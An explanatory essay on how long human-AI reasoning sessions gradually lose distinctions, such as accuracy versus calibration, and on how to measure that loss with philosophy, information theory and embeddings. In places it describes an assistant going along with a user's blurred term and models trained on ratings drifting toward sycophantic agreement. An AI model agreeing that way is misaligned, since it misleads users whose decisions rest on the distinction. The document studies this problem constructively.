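# Measuring gradual loss of conceptual precision in long human-AI reasoning sessions

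## How a conversation can lose a distinction without saying anything false

A person and an AI system can gradually lose conceptual precision over a long reasoning session. They start with terms that distinguish certain cases and end with terms that no longer do, although neither has said anything false or decided to drop a distinction. People now work through research plans, contracts and policies with AI assistants over dozens of messages, and their final decisions depend on the distinctions they can still make.

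A *distinction* is a difference between kinds of cases that the participants treat as relevant to their question. *Conceptual precision* is how finely and consistently a set of terms separates the cases that matter for a given purpose, so the same terms can be precise enough for one purpose and too coarse for another. *Erosion* is the loss of a distinction without anyone proposing, noticing or justifying the loss. No published study appears to have measured erosion directly in long human-AI sessions. The available evidence comes from related work, including experiments on long conversations, and much of it used models older than those of late 2026.

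### How a model's replies become its input

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what should follow the text it has received. A *turn* is a person's message and the model's reply, though some researchers count these as two turns. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each request to its models as independent and stateless. To continue a conversation, the software therefore has to resend the earlier messages, including the model's replies, followed by the new one.

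The *context window* is the text that a model can take into account when it writes its next reply. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* lists a window of one million tokens for the company's newest models (a token is a word or a piece of one), and few conversations come near that. Even so, some chat interfaces drop the oldest messages first, and others use compaction, which replaces the early part of a long conversation with a summary. If the participants set out a distinction carefully in their second turn, the model may have only a paraphrase of it by the two-hundredth.

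A model's earlier replies become part of its input, so their wording influences what it writes later. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) studied this in logs of real chats in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*. In one chat, a user asked for code that used one method of analysis and then asked for a different method, but the model kept a setting that belonged only to the first. A second model, used as an annotator, found similar carry-over in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 (14.3%). The researchers then took the 96 cases in the three most common categories, replaced the earlier replies with unrelated filler of the same length, and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The annotator found no carry-over in the new answers. This is partly expected, because the filler contained nothing relevant to carry over, but it rules out length alone as the cause. The study counted repeated errors and misread requests,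 but a word that has become too coarse could carry over in the same way.

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a word or passage, chosen so that similar uses lie close together. One of the models in OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* turns a piece of text into 1,536 numbers by default, and the distance between two lists measures how related the texts are. Researchers can use embeddings to follow a word's use through a transcript, but closely related texts can still make different claims. "The system is usually right" and "the system knows when it is right" would probably lie close together, yet a user who treats them as equivalent can make a serious mistake.

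### An example: accuracy, calibration and "reliable"

In an invented example, the manager of an insurance office has a system that answers customers' questions about their policies. The manager talks with an AI assistant to decide which answers the staff should check before customers receive them.

Near the start, the manager writes, "It got 90 of the 100 test questions right, but it claimed 99% confidence on every one. I want to keep those two things apart." The assistant agrees and gives the usual terms for them. *Accuracy* is how often a system is right, and *calibration* is how well its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The assistant writes, "So the accuracy is good, and the calibration is poor."

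By the standard definition of the second property, a system that states 80% confidence should succeed 80% of the time (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026). To measure how far a system falls short, researchers commonly group its answers by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and average those gaps, weighted by group size. The result is the *expected calibration error*. All of the insurance system's answers fall into one group, so its error is |0.90 − 0.99| = 0.09. This figure doesn't show whether the system is overconfident or underconfident, so *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses a signed measure, average confidence minus accuracy. Here that gives 0.99 − 0.90, or nine percentage points of overconfidence.

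An hour later, the manager and the assistant are discussing dates and costs. "So it was reliable in the test," the manager writes. "Yes, it was reliable," the assistant replies, "and that makes a spring launch realistic." Both statements are true if "reliable" means usually right. Neither speaker asks about calibration. Near the end of the conversation, the manager suggests that, with a system this reliable, staff need only check low-confidence answers. The assistant drafts the rule: "Staff will review every answer with a stated confidence below 95%."

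No answer has a stated confidence below 95%, so the staff will review nothing. If the test is a fair guide, about one in ten answers sent to customers will be wrong. To see this, the manager needed the distinction from the first few minutes.

An automatic fact-checker would find nothing to report. Programs of this kind commonly split a text into short claims and compare each with a source:

| Claim in the transcript | What the checker compares it with | Result |
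|---|---|---|
| The system answered 90 of 100 test questions correctly. | Test record: 90 correct answers | Supported |
| The system stated 99% confidence on every question. | Test record: 99% on all 100 answers | Supported |
| The system's calibration is poor. | Test record: a gap of nine points | Supported |
| The system was reliable in the test. | Test record: 90 correct answers | Supported |
| Staff will review every answer below 95%. | The office's new written procedure | Supported |

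The example is invented, but accuracy can also improve while calibration worsens in real systems. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow requests. On multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points and expected calibration error by 13.1 points. For the smallest Gemma 3 model in the study, accuracy rose from 49% to 57% while calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.38. Calling the tuned model "more reliable" would be right about its accuracy but badly wrong about its calibration.

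The same experiments suggest why an assistant might not question its own word. The researchers showed each model an answer, either in the model's own reply or in the user's message, and asked how likely it was to be correct. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how they asked. The models (Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3) are older than current ones, and the answers were test options, not loose descriptions, so the link to the insurance case is only suggestive.

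Two speakers also normally settle on one word. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) measured how much each side adopts the other's vocabulary in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. On nouns, the model's convergence score was .442 and the users' was .141. Shared wording does not guarantee shared meaning. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), pairs of players described abstract figures to each other over 50 rounds. Human pairs cut their descriptions from about 20 words to 6 and reached 93% accuracy. Pairs of one person and GPT-5 were still using about 30 words at the end, with roughly 70% accuracy. When the researchers instructed GPT-5 to write short, humanlike descriptions, length fell to the human level but accuracy remained well below it. Those players learned after every round whether they had understood each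 other, whereas the manager and the assistant get no such signal about "reliable".

"Reliability" has other senses too. Rabanser and colleagues, drawing on aviation and nuclear engineering, divide it into consistency, robustness, predictability (which includes calibration) and safety, and treat all four as independent of accuracy. By that definition, a score of 90 out of 100 would not show that the system is reliable in any of these senses.

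The philosopher David Lewis described in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979) how a conversation's standards of precision can change as people talk. "France is hexagonal" is true enough for many purposes but not for others. If somebody makes a remark that is acceptable only by loose standards, and nobody objects, the standards drop to fit it, and other loose remarks become acceptable too. Lewis also thought that standards rise more smoothly than they fall, because a loose remark may still seem slightly wrong after the others have accepted it. If so, that feeling may give a speaker a chance to notice the slide. Whether people in long sessions with an AI assistant act on it is an open question.

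### Four forms of loss

In the insurance case *two categories merge*: "its accuracy is good and its calibration is poor" gives way to "it is reliable". One label now covers properties that the speakers had deliberately set against each other. (Information theory offers a way to calculate how much such a merger loses.)

A second form is a *boundary shift*, in which a term comes to cover different cases while the number of categories stays the same. Suppose that "error" at first includes any answer that would mislead a customer, and later includes only answers that state a wrong amount. An answer that leaves out an important exclusion would then no longer count as an error. Counting the terms in use would not reveal the shift, because the vocabulary is unchanged.

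*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes ambiguous terms from vague ones. An ambiguous term has several separate meanings. "Harmful", for example, may refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. A vague term, such as "tall", has one meaning with an unclear edge. A merger leaves the speakers with an ambiguous word. Boundary shifts happen most easily with vague words, because no single step across the edge looks like a mistake.

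Third, *a qualifier disappears*. A qualifier is a word or clause that limits a claim's scope, certainty or source. "In our test, on routine questions, it was right 90% of the time" becomes "it is right 90% of the time". The shorter sentence may be true, but the evidence doesn't support all of it. A fact-checker is most likely to catch this form of loss, if it compares the later sentence with the earlier one.

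Finally, *a general word replaces a specific one*, as when "it misreads handwritten dates" becomes "it has some data problems". The second statement is true whenever the first is, so the change introduces no falsehood, but a colleague who reads only the second will not know what to fix.

These forms overlap. Changing "accurate" to "reliable" introduces a more general word and also merges two categories, and a qualifier often disappears in the same sentence where a boundary moves.

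### Changes that are not erosion

Speakers often drop distinctions for good reasons. The manager might write, "For the board I will just say it is reliable, and put the calibration figures in the appendix." This is deliberate simplification, because the manager knows what the short version omits and can restore it. Or the manager might announce that "reliable" will now mean right at least 90% of the time. An announced change in what a term means is *explicit redefinition*, and it gives the assistant an opportunity to object.

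A change of topic is harder to judge. Calibration has no bearing on the training schedule, so the speakers lose nothing by not mentioning it while they discuss the schedule. They lose the distinction only if they return to the question of which answers to check and no longer use it. A justified change of mind is different, because the speakers have a reason to drop the distinction. If a second test showed that a new version of the system's confidence matched its results, they could reasonably stop treating calibration as a separate concern.

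Some software already handles announced changes. *SKG-Eval* (2026), a method for evaluating long dialogues, gives the example of a user who asks for a new advertising slogan. The request signals the program to remove the old slogan from the statements it compares, so that it does not count the new one as a contradiction. Erosion has no such signal, because by definition nobody proposed the change. A transcript can show that nobody mentioned calibration again, but not whether the manager still has the difference in mind and would draw it if asked.

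### Why fact-checkers and contradiction checkers miss it

The fact-checker's weakness is that it splits a text into statements and checks each one separately. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a close parallel to the insurance case. A generated paragraph about "Dick Hanley" mixed facts about two men of that name, one from American football and one a swimmer, so a reader would believe they were one person. FActScore, a widely used checking method, gave the paragraph 100% because Wikipedia supported every statement about one Hanley or the other.

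Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested the weakness on a larger scale. They took 1,303 summaries of stories and rearranged the events so that true statements implied false causes. They measured how well different checkers could tell the honest version from the misleading one, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. FActScore got 50.5. The best result, 64.2, came from GPT-4o mini when it judged each text as a whole. That result is weak evidence of what a current model could do, because the study tested rearranged events rather than merged concepts and used models from 2024 and 2025. FActScore's result is more instructive, because a stronger model does not help much if the program shows it one claim at a time.

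Even a perfect check of each claim would miss what readers infer from it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, accepts that a logically sound claim can mislead when readers infer more from it than its premises support. For example, a reader told that "the system was reliable" may infer that its confidence figures are usable. Nobody stated that inference, so it isn't on the list of claims to check.

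*Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) summarizes the common design of contradiction checkers, in which a model labels a pair of sentences as entailment (the first implies the second), contradiction, or neutral. Such a checker can miss the forms of loss. "Its calibration is poor" and "it was reliable in the test" are compatible if "reliable" means accurate, so the sensible label is neutral. "It misreads handwritten dates" implies "it has some data problems", so the label is entailment. After a boundary shift, the two sentences can be identical, and a checker will label them entailment even though the speakers now have different cases in mind. On Lewis's account, too, a claim that meets loose standards does not contradict an earlier claim made under strict ones.

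More context helps these programs find contradictions. *VISTA* (2025), which checks dialogue claim by claim, missed many real contradictions until its developers added the full conversation. In one comparison, this raised its score by 61.2 points on a 100-point scale. But an eroded distinction may leave no contradiction to find, even in the full conversation. A current model might well notice the slide to "reliable" if asked to look for lost distinctions. That would be a different test, and its designers would have to show that it does not also flag harmless simplifications.

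### How close the existing evidence comes

Researchers who classify failed conversations have mostly looked for other faults. The categories in *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) include a conversation that drifts from the user's goal, an assistant that confidently states false information, and an assistant that contradicts itself without admitting it. The insurance conversation fits none of these. It stays on its goal, and its only real failure is a review rule that will never apply.

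*Stance Drift* (2026) comes closer to the loss of qualifiers. It reports that language models often failed to preserve a text's original position when they expanded and then condensed it. The models sometimes read a cautiously worded argument in favour of a proposal as an argument against it. In those cases, they misread the purpose of the qualifier rather than dropping it. The study covers messages passed through a model, with no second participant who could object.

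The closest match is probably *Illusion of Alignment* (2026), which studies people who appear to agree in a dialogue but understand the agreement differently. Disagreements over definitions made up only 24.2% of the cases in its constructed dataset and 18.1% of those from real meetings, so most of its evidence is not about the meaning of a term. The paper also studies disagreement, whereas the manager and the assistant may share the same blurred idea of "reliable" and agree completely.

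## Theory: when two meanings have become one

*Equivocation* is the fallacy of using a term in different senses at different steps of an argument, so that the conclusion only seems to follow. The manager in the insurance example argues that the system is reliable, that staff can skip the high-confidence answers of a reliable system, and that staff can therefore skip this system's high-confidence answers. In the first premise, "reliable" means usually right, and in the second it means that the system's confidence matches its results. Both premises are true in these senses, but the conclusion is false.

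Experts make the same mistake. Scientists often say that evidence "confirms" a hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* explains that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap distinguished two meanings of the word. Evidence E *absolutely* confirms a hypothesis H if P(H|E), the probability of H given E, is above some threshold. E *incrementally* confirms H if P(H|E) is greater than P(H), the probability of H before the evidence. A test result that raises the probability of a rare disease from 1% to 10% confirms the diagnosis incrementally, but not absolutely if the threshold is 50%. A result that lowers the probability from 95% to 90% counts against the diagnosis but leaves it absolutely confirmed.

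In 1945 Carl Hempel showed that several plausible principles about confirmation together imply that every hypothesis confirms every other. Carnap argued that this absurd result came from mixing principles that are true of absolute confirmation with others that are true of incremental confirmation. He also admitted that he had conflated the two senses in parts of the first edition of *Logical Foundations of Probability*, even though the book opens with a chapter on how to make concepts exact.

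An equivocal argument is evidence of erosion but doesn't prove it, because a person can equivocate once by accident and still see the difference between the two meanings as soon as somebody mentions it. Erosion can also occur without any equivocal argument, if the participants never draw a conclusion that depends on the blurred word.

### Making a term exact, and the charge of changing the subject

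Carnap's remedy was *explication*, the replacement of an inexact concept with a more exact one for a particular purpose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives the 2006 definition of "planet" as a simple case. New discoveries had left astronomers unsure what to call certain bodies orbiting the Sun. The International Astronomical Union decided that a planet must orbit the Sun, have enough mass for gravity to make it nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Pluto was the only one of the nine recognized planets that did not qualify.

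Explication has two steps, which Brun (2015) sets out in detail in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*. Someone explicating a term first separates its senses and picks out the intended one, usually with examples of what it does and does not cover. They then introduce a replacement with explicit rules for its use. Carnap wanted the replacement to be similar enough to the old concept to take its place in the relevant contexts. It should also be more exact, useful for stating general laws, and as simple as the other requirements allow. It need not cover the same cases. For example, biologists' replacement for the everyday concept of a fish leaves out whales.

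Brun points out that the everyday concept of a fish suits fishmongers well, and only biological theory needed a different one. So a term that has become coarser is a problem only if somebody needs the finer meaning.

Carnap was sympathetic to the philosopher Arne Naess's way of comparing precision, by which one expression is more precise than another if it has only some of the other's reasonable interpretations. (The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reverses the relation, which would make the more ambiguous expression the more precise one.) By Naess's standard, "accurate" is more precise than "reliable", because "reliable" can mean accurate and several other things. The comparison doesn't help with a boundary shift between two equally clear meanings, because neither is more precise.

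Erosion looks much like explication in reverse. The manager and the assistant replace two exact terms with one inexact term, "reliable", and never say what the new term is for. "Reliable" is simpler than the terms it replaces and similar enough to be mistaken for either, which may be why nobody objects, but it is not exact enough for the decision about staff checks.

P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 even to open and deliberate replacement, arguing that a philosopher who replaces an ordinary concept with an exact scientific one has changed the subject without solving the original problem. McPherson and Plunkett (2021), in *Topic Continuity in Conceptual Engineering and Beyond*, quote a more recent version from Herman Cappelen, that people who accept such a replacement have "the illusion of an answer". The manager is in much the same position, because the question about staff checks depended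 on calibration but the answer rests on accuracy.

Carnap replied that many philosophical problems arise only from the ambiguity of ordinary language, so nothing is lost if a question disappears when someone states it more clearly. He also denied that there is a sharp line between ordinary and exact language, since exact language developed gradually. Neither reply helps the manager, because the manager's original question was clearer than the one that replaced it.

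Many philosophers in *conceptual engineering*, the field that works on improving concepts, accept part of Strawson's point. They agree that a new meaning should keep the old topic, and argue that some new meanings do. They disagree about how to tell whether the topic is the same. Some ask whether the word would still pick out the same things in every possible situation, some whether it still serves the same function, and some whether ordinary speakers would describe the old and new users as saying the same thing. McPherson and Plunkett argue that no single test suits every context. They propose that "topic continuity" should track several concerns, including smooth communication and preserving what matters to the people in the conversation, and that their weights should vary with context. For an eroded term, preserving what matters to the participants seems the most useful of these, because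 it directs attention to the question they set out to answer.

The debate is still open. Sundell (2020), in *Changing the Subject*, argues that Cappelen's reply succeeds if the objection rests on everyday judgments about whether people are discussing the same thing, but fails against another version. *On Strawson's critique of explication as a method in philosophy* (2020) argues that "changing the subject" is an unfair summary of what Strawson wrote, and *The Old Problem Problem* argues that no answer to the objection is fully satisfactory yet. Anyone measuring erosion therefore can't adopt a ready-made test of whether a word has kept its topic.

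### Banning the disputed word

Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, describes a way to find out whether people disagree about the facts or only about a word. In an old example from William James, a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. People who disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel have nothing left to argue about once they notice that "going round" has two meanings. He does go round the squirrel if the phrase means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it.

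In Chalmers's test, the people in a dispute stop using the suspect word and any undisputed synonyms. They then look for a sentence without those words that is part of the original dispute and that they still disagree about. If they find one, they disagreed about more than a word; otherwise, the dispute was probably verbal. For example, people who argue about whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer can still disagree about what he did with a knife, while people who argue about whether Pluto is a planet may find that they agree on everything else about it.

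Two people can also accept the same sentence because they understand a key word in it differently. Chalmers mentions this *merely verbal agreement* only briefly, but the insurance conversation is closer to it than to a dispute. Chalmers also recommends banning the key word when only one person has made a claim, to find out what the claim means.

Suppose someone stops the insurance conversation near its end, bans the words "reliable", "dependable" and "trustworthy", and asks the manager and the assistant separately what they have concluded about the system. If both reply that it answered 90 of 100 questions correctly and was much too confident, they have kept the distinction and were using "reliable" only as shorthand. If the manager replies that the system is usually right, while the assistant replies that staff can trust its confidence scores, they agreed only on the word.

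But they may also both reply that the system is usually right and that its confidence scores will therefore show which answers need checking. We would expect this if both had lost the distinction, and looking for disagreement between them would not detect the loss.

The test can still work if it compares each participant with their own earlier statements. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, define disagreement broadly enough to include disagreement with one's past self, and give Barack Obama's change of view on gay marriage as an example. Near the start, the manager wrote that being right and being suitably confident were separate matters. At the end, the manager infers one from the other. Once the word "reliable" is removed, the conflict between the two positions is easy to see.

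Chalmers also suggests replacing a disputed word with numbered ones. Let reliable₁ mean "right at least 90% of the time" and reliable₂ mean "stating a confidence that matches how often it is right". The insurance system is reliable₁ but not reliable₂. If it were reliable₂, staff could use its confidence scores to choose which answers to check, but being reliable₁ is not enough for that. A manager who had to write the number each time would have to decide which property the rule depended on.

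Chalmers allows one exception to the test. If a language had "good" as its only moral word, banning that word would leave speakers unable to state a real moral disagreement. Chalmers calls this *vocabulary exhaustion* and expects it to be rare in a language as rich as English, where it would affect only the most basic concepts. But a single person knows fewer words than their language contains. A manager who has forgotten the word "calibration" might struggle to explain the distinction it marks and still recognize it at once in two example systems. Failing to restate a distinction is therefore weak evidence of having lost it, and a contrast case, which requires only a judgment about examples, would be a fairer test.

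### Arguing over what a word should mean

Chalmers thinks that once people agree on the facts, arguing about a word is usually pointless. He makes exceptions for laws and contracts, and for charged words such as "torture". Plunkett and Sundell think such arguments are worth having much more often. In one of their examples, two cooks taste the same chili, and one calls it spicy while the other says it isn't spicy at all. They agree about how it tastes, but cooks tend to stop adding spice once everybody calls a dish spicy, so the choice of word affects what they do next. Plunkett and Sundell call such an exchange a *metalinguistic negotiation*. The speakers use a word in competing ways, and each is in effect arguing for a way of using it, often without realizing it.

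A related example from the linguist Chris Barker shows how a statement can set the standard for a word. A visitor at a party asks what counts as tall in this country. The host nods towards the physicist Richard Feynman and says, "Around here, Feynman is tall." The visitor can already see Feynman's height, and so learns only how people there use "tall". The manager's remark that the system "was reliable in the test" is similar. Both speakers already know the results, so the remark mainly establishes that 90 correct answers out of 100 are enough for "reliable", whatever the confidence scores were.

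The cooks' disagreement is easy to find in a transcript because one of them says no, whereas the assistant says yes. If the assistant had written, "It was accurate, but I wouldn't call it reliable", the two speakers would have had to discuss the word and might have explicitly redefined it. Sentences that apply a new word to facts both speakers already know may therefore be good places to look for the start of a merger, although many will be harmless summaries.

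Agreeing on how to use a word does not settle every question that depends on it. Marques argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that negotiating over a word is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. The manager and a colleague might agree on exactly what "reliable" means and still disagree about how many wrong answers customers should have to put up with.

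AI assistants may be especially likely to skip the negotiation. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that models trained on people's ratings learn to agree with whoever is talking to them, and that this can hide a difference in meaning. They build on Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that a word's meaning lies in how people use it. A user and a model can both talk about "fairness" in school admissions without sharing a meaning. The user might mean the same rules for every applicant, while the model's advice assumes similar results for different groups. If the model just repeats the user's phrasing whenever the user objects, the user may never find out. Vishwarupe and colleagues want models to give a specific reason whenever they change position, so that the user can see what the model's use of the word depended on.

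This part of the paper is a philosophical argument. The accompanying experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, both older than the models of late 2026, and looked at whether the models moved towards a user's opinion and how well they justified the move. It did not test whether the user and the model meant the same thing by a word. A model could also fail in the opposite way by questioning so many ordinary words that users can't finish a conversation.

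### Measuring how much a merger loses

Information theory can be used to measure the loss. A *partition* divides cases into groups, called cells, with each case in exactly one cell. If the participants sort the same cases near the start of a session and again near the end, comparing the two partitions, P₀ and Pₜ, can show which distinctions have disappeared.

Suppose that the insurance office is comparing eight systems. Two are accurate and well calibrated, two are accurate and badly calibrated, two are inaccurate and well calibrated, and two are inaccurate and badly calibrated. At the start, the manager's terms sort them into these four cells. The amount of information in a partition is its *entropy*:

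H(P) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of cases in cell i. Each cell holds a quarter of the systems, so the entropy is 4 × ¼ × 2 = 2 bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely, and two such questions (is it accurate, and is it well calibrated?) are enough to place any of the eight systems in its cell.

The loss is the *conditional entropy* of the early partition given the late one. It measures how uncertain somebody would still be about a system's original cell if they knew only its new cell:

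H(P₀|Pₜ) = −Σ pᵢⱼ log₂ (pᵢⱼ / pⱼ)

In this formula, pᵢⱼ is the share of cases in cell i of the early partition and cell j of the late one, and pⱼ is the share in cell j of the late one. If "reliable" has come to mean only "accurate", the late partition has two cells with four systems each. Each late cell combines two early cells of equal size, so it takes one yes-or-no question to tell them apart, and the loss is 1 bit.

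Swapping the partitions in the formula gives the gain, H(Pₜ|P₀), which measures how much the later terms distinguish that the early terms did not. Here the gain is 0 because each old cell lies entirely inside a new one. The sum of loss and gain is the *variation of information*, a standard measure of how far apart two partitions are. For this merger it is 1 bit.

A boundary shift gives a different pattern. Suppose the manager judges eight of the system's answers and counts four as errors and four as acceptable. One of the errors left out an important exclusion. By the end of the session the manager accepts that answer, which leaves three errors and five acceptable answers. Somebody who knows only that an answer is now acceptable can't tell whether it always was. Since one of the five acceptable answers used to be an error, the uncertainty about an acceptable answer's original label is about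 0.72 bits. Averaged over all eight answers, the loss is ⅝ × 0.72, or about 0.45 bits.

The new partition also gains about 0.41 bits, because it separates one of the four old errors from the other three. This gain means only that the late terms make a distinction the early terms lacked, not that the manager's judgment has improved. The variation of information is about 0.86 bits, so it detects a change that a count of terms would miss.

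Replacing several specific words with one general word is a merger, so the calculation is the same. Detecting a missing qualifier takes a little more preparation. To catch the change from "right 90% of the time on routine questions" to "right 90% of the time", the cases would have to include both routine and unusual questions, and participants would have to judge whether the claim applies to each.

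The result depends on how the speakers group the cases, not on the labels they use. If they rename "accurate" and "well calibrated" but still sort the systems in the same way, loss and gain are both 0. This is useful because new vocabulary is often harmless, but it also means that two people could use the same labels for opposite groups and loss and gain would still be 0. The choice of cases also affects the result. If the manager judged 16 answers instead of eight, half of them errors, and one error became acceptable, the loss would fall to about 0.28 bits. Figures from different sessions are therefore comparable only if the cases are, and anyone can lower the loss by adding easy cases.

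### Vague words, typical cases and unimportant distinctions

A partition puts every case on one side of a line or the other, but vague words such as "tall" do not. Plunkett and Sundell follow an account on which "tall" always means being above some threshold of height, and the context sets the threshold. A person can be tall for a philosopher but not for a basketball player. "Reliable" probably works similarly, since 90% may be enough for an internal pilot but not for answers to customers. If the manager sorts the systems with the pilot in mind at the start and customers in mind at the end, the partitions will differ even though the manager has not lost anything. Whoever asks the questions therefore has to state the same purpose both times.

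A fixed context doesn't remove borderline cases. One way to account for them is to record how often a person applies the word to each case and calculate the *mutual information* between word and case, which measures how much information the word gives about the case. Suppose the manager divides eight answers cleanly into four errors and four acceptable ones. The word "error" then carries 1 bit. Later, the manager classifies six of the answers as before but calls the other two, one from each group, errors only half the time. This uncertainty reduces the information the word carries to 0.75 bits.

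That graded measure detects blurred boundaries well but is poor at detecting a boundary that has moved and stayed sharp. In the earlier shift from a clean four-four division to a clean three-five division, mutual information falls only from 1 bit to about 0.95, because the new line is as sharp as the old one. A careful study would therefore report mutual information alongside the variation of information. It would also have to ask about the same cases several times, because a person who is unsure about a borderline case can easily give different answers on two occasions, and a single comparison would make that look like change.

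A different worry is that some concepts lack definitions. Wittgenstein pointed out that games have no one feature in common and resemble each other in overlapping ways, like members of a family. Psychologists who study prototypes have found that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others, as when they treat a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin. The partition measure still works for such concepts, because it requires only judgments about cases. Chalmers makes a similar point about *Moby-Dick*, whose narrator insists that a whale is a fish. The narrator and the biologist Linnaeus can agree about every feature of whales and differ only over the word, even if neither of them could define "fish".

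A change in what seems typical is harder to catch. Suppose the manager at first considers a misleading omission a perfect example of an error, and later a doubtful one that still just counts. The partition has not changed, so the measured loss is 0. Yet when asking staff to "look out for errors", the manager may now have only wrong amounts in mind. Asking the manager to rate on a scale how good an example of an error each case is would probably show the change. Nobody has established how far such a rating has to drop before it affects what people decide.

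The most serious objection is that some distinctions are not worth keeping. If the manager had at first sorted the eight systems by logo colour, forgetting the colours would lose as many bits as forgetting an equally even division by calibration. The natural reply is to measure only the information that matters to a decision. Let D be the partition that answers the participants' question. The relevant loss is then H(D|Pₜ) − H(D|P₀), the extra uncertainty about the answer from using the late terms instead of the early ones. For the same eight systems, the table gives this loss for two questions and two meanings that "reliable" might have acquired.

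| Late meaning of "reliable" | Loss if all distinctions count equally | Loss for "Does its confidence match its results?" | Loss for "Is it usually right?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit | 0 bits |
| Accurate and well calibrated | 1.19 bits | 0.69 bits | 0.69 bits |

The stricter meaning is better for the decision about staff checks, because every system that is reliable in this sense has usable confidence scores, whereas the looser meaning gives the manager no information about calibration. If all distinctions count equally, the stricter meaning looks worse, because it groups six different systems as "not reliable". For a question that depends only on accuracy, the looser meaning loses no relevant information.

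Somebody still has to choose the question. Participants who have forgotten why calibration mattered may sincerely say at the end that it has nothing to do with their decision, and a measure weighted by that opinion would show no loss. Fixing the question at the start avoids this, but it counts a sensible change of plan as a loss. It also gives no weight to distinctions that become important later for a purpose nobody foresaw. One partial solution is to have someone outside the session write down the question and the cases beforehand and review them when the participants announce a change of goal.

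The calculation also gives the same figure whether the participants announced a change or never noticed it. A manager who gives up the calibration distinction for a stated reason loses the same 1 bit as one who stops making it without noticing. Finding out which happened requires going back to the transcript.

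## Measures of changing word use in the transcript

Computational linguists usually measure changes in word meaning over decades or centuries. For a given word, they collect sentences from an earlier and a later period and turn each use into an embedding that depends on the surrounding sentence. Then they calculate how far apart the two sets of embeddings are. The distance for "plane" between the 19th century and recent decades is large because the word has largely stopped meaning a carpenter's tool and now usually means an aircraft. Anyone with a transcript can run the same calculation by treating the early turns as one period and the late turns as the other.

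Researchers still test many of these methods on data from SemEval-2020 Task 1, a competition. The English data covers 37 words in texts from 1810 to 1860 and from 1960 to 2010, and human annotators scored how much each word had changed. Researchers usually score a method by the Spearman correlation between its ranking of the words and the annotators' ranking, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. A high score shows that a method can rank large historical changes, but it is only weak evidence that the method would notice a small change during an afternoon's session.

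### Distances between early and late uses

Let A be the embeddings of a word's early uses and B those of its late uses. The distance δ between two embeddings is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. *Average pairwise distance* compares every early use with every late one:

APD(A, B) = Σ δ(a, b) / (|A| × |B|)

Here |A| and |B| are the numbers of uses, and the sum covers every pair of an early use a and a late use b. *Prototype distance* first averages each set and then compares the two averages:

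PRT(A, B) = δ(mean of A, mean of B)

Suppose a manager uses "reliable" twice near the start of a session, once about a system's answers and once about its confidence scores. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two, with (1, 0) for a use purely about accuracy and (0, 1) for one purely about calibration. Two hours later the manager uses the word twice more, both times about accuracy. The four distances between early and late uses are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the average pairwise distance is 0.5. The early average is (0.5, 0.5) and the late average is (1, 0). The cosine of the angle between them is 0.71, so the prototype distance is 0.29.

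Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection*, proposed looking for each use's closest counterpart in the other period. Their *average minimum distance* has a separate value for each direction:

AMD(A → B) = Σ min δ(a, b) / |A|

The minimum is the distance from an early use a to the nearest late use, and the sum adds these distances for all early uses. AMD(B → A) instead measures from each late use to the nearest early use, and the overall score is the average of the two directions. The symmetric version, SAMD, matches each early use with a different late use by repeatedly taking the closest remaining pair, so one unusual sentence can't be the match for many others.

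The table shows what these measures give for the same two early uses and three possible pairs of late uses.

| Late uses of "reliable" | APD | PRT | AMD, early → late | AMD, late → early | SAMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One about accuracy, one about calibration | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both about accuracy | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Both halfway between the two | 0.29 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

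Average pairwise distance is 0.50 when nothing has changed, because it includes the variety in meaning the word had from the start. It is lower when the two meanings have blurred into one. Prototype distance does not detect this blurring, because the average of two separate meanings is the same as the average of two blends. The minimum distances distinguish all three cases.

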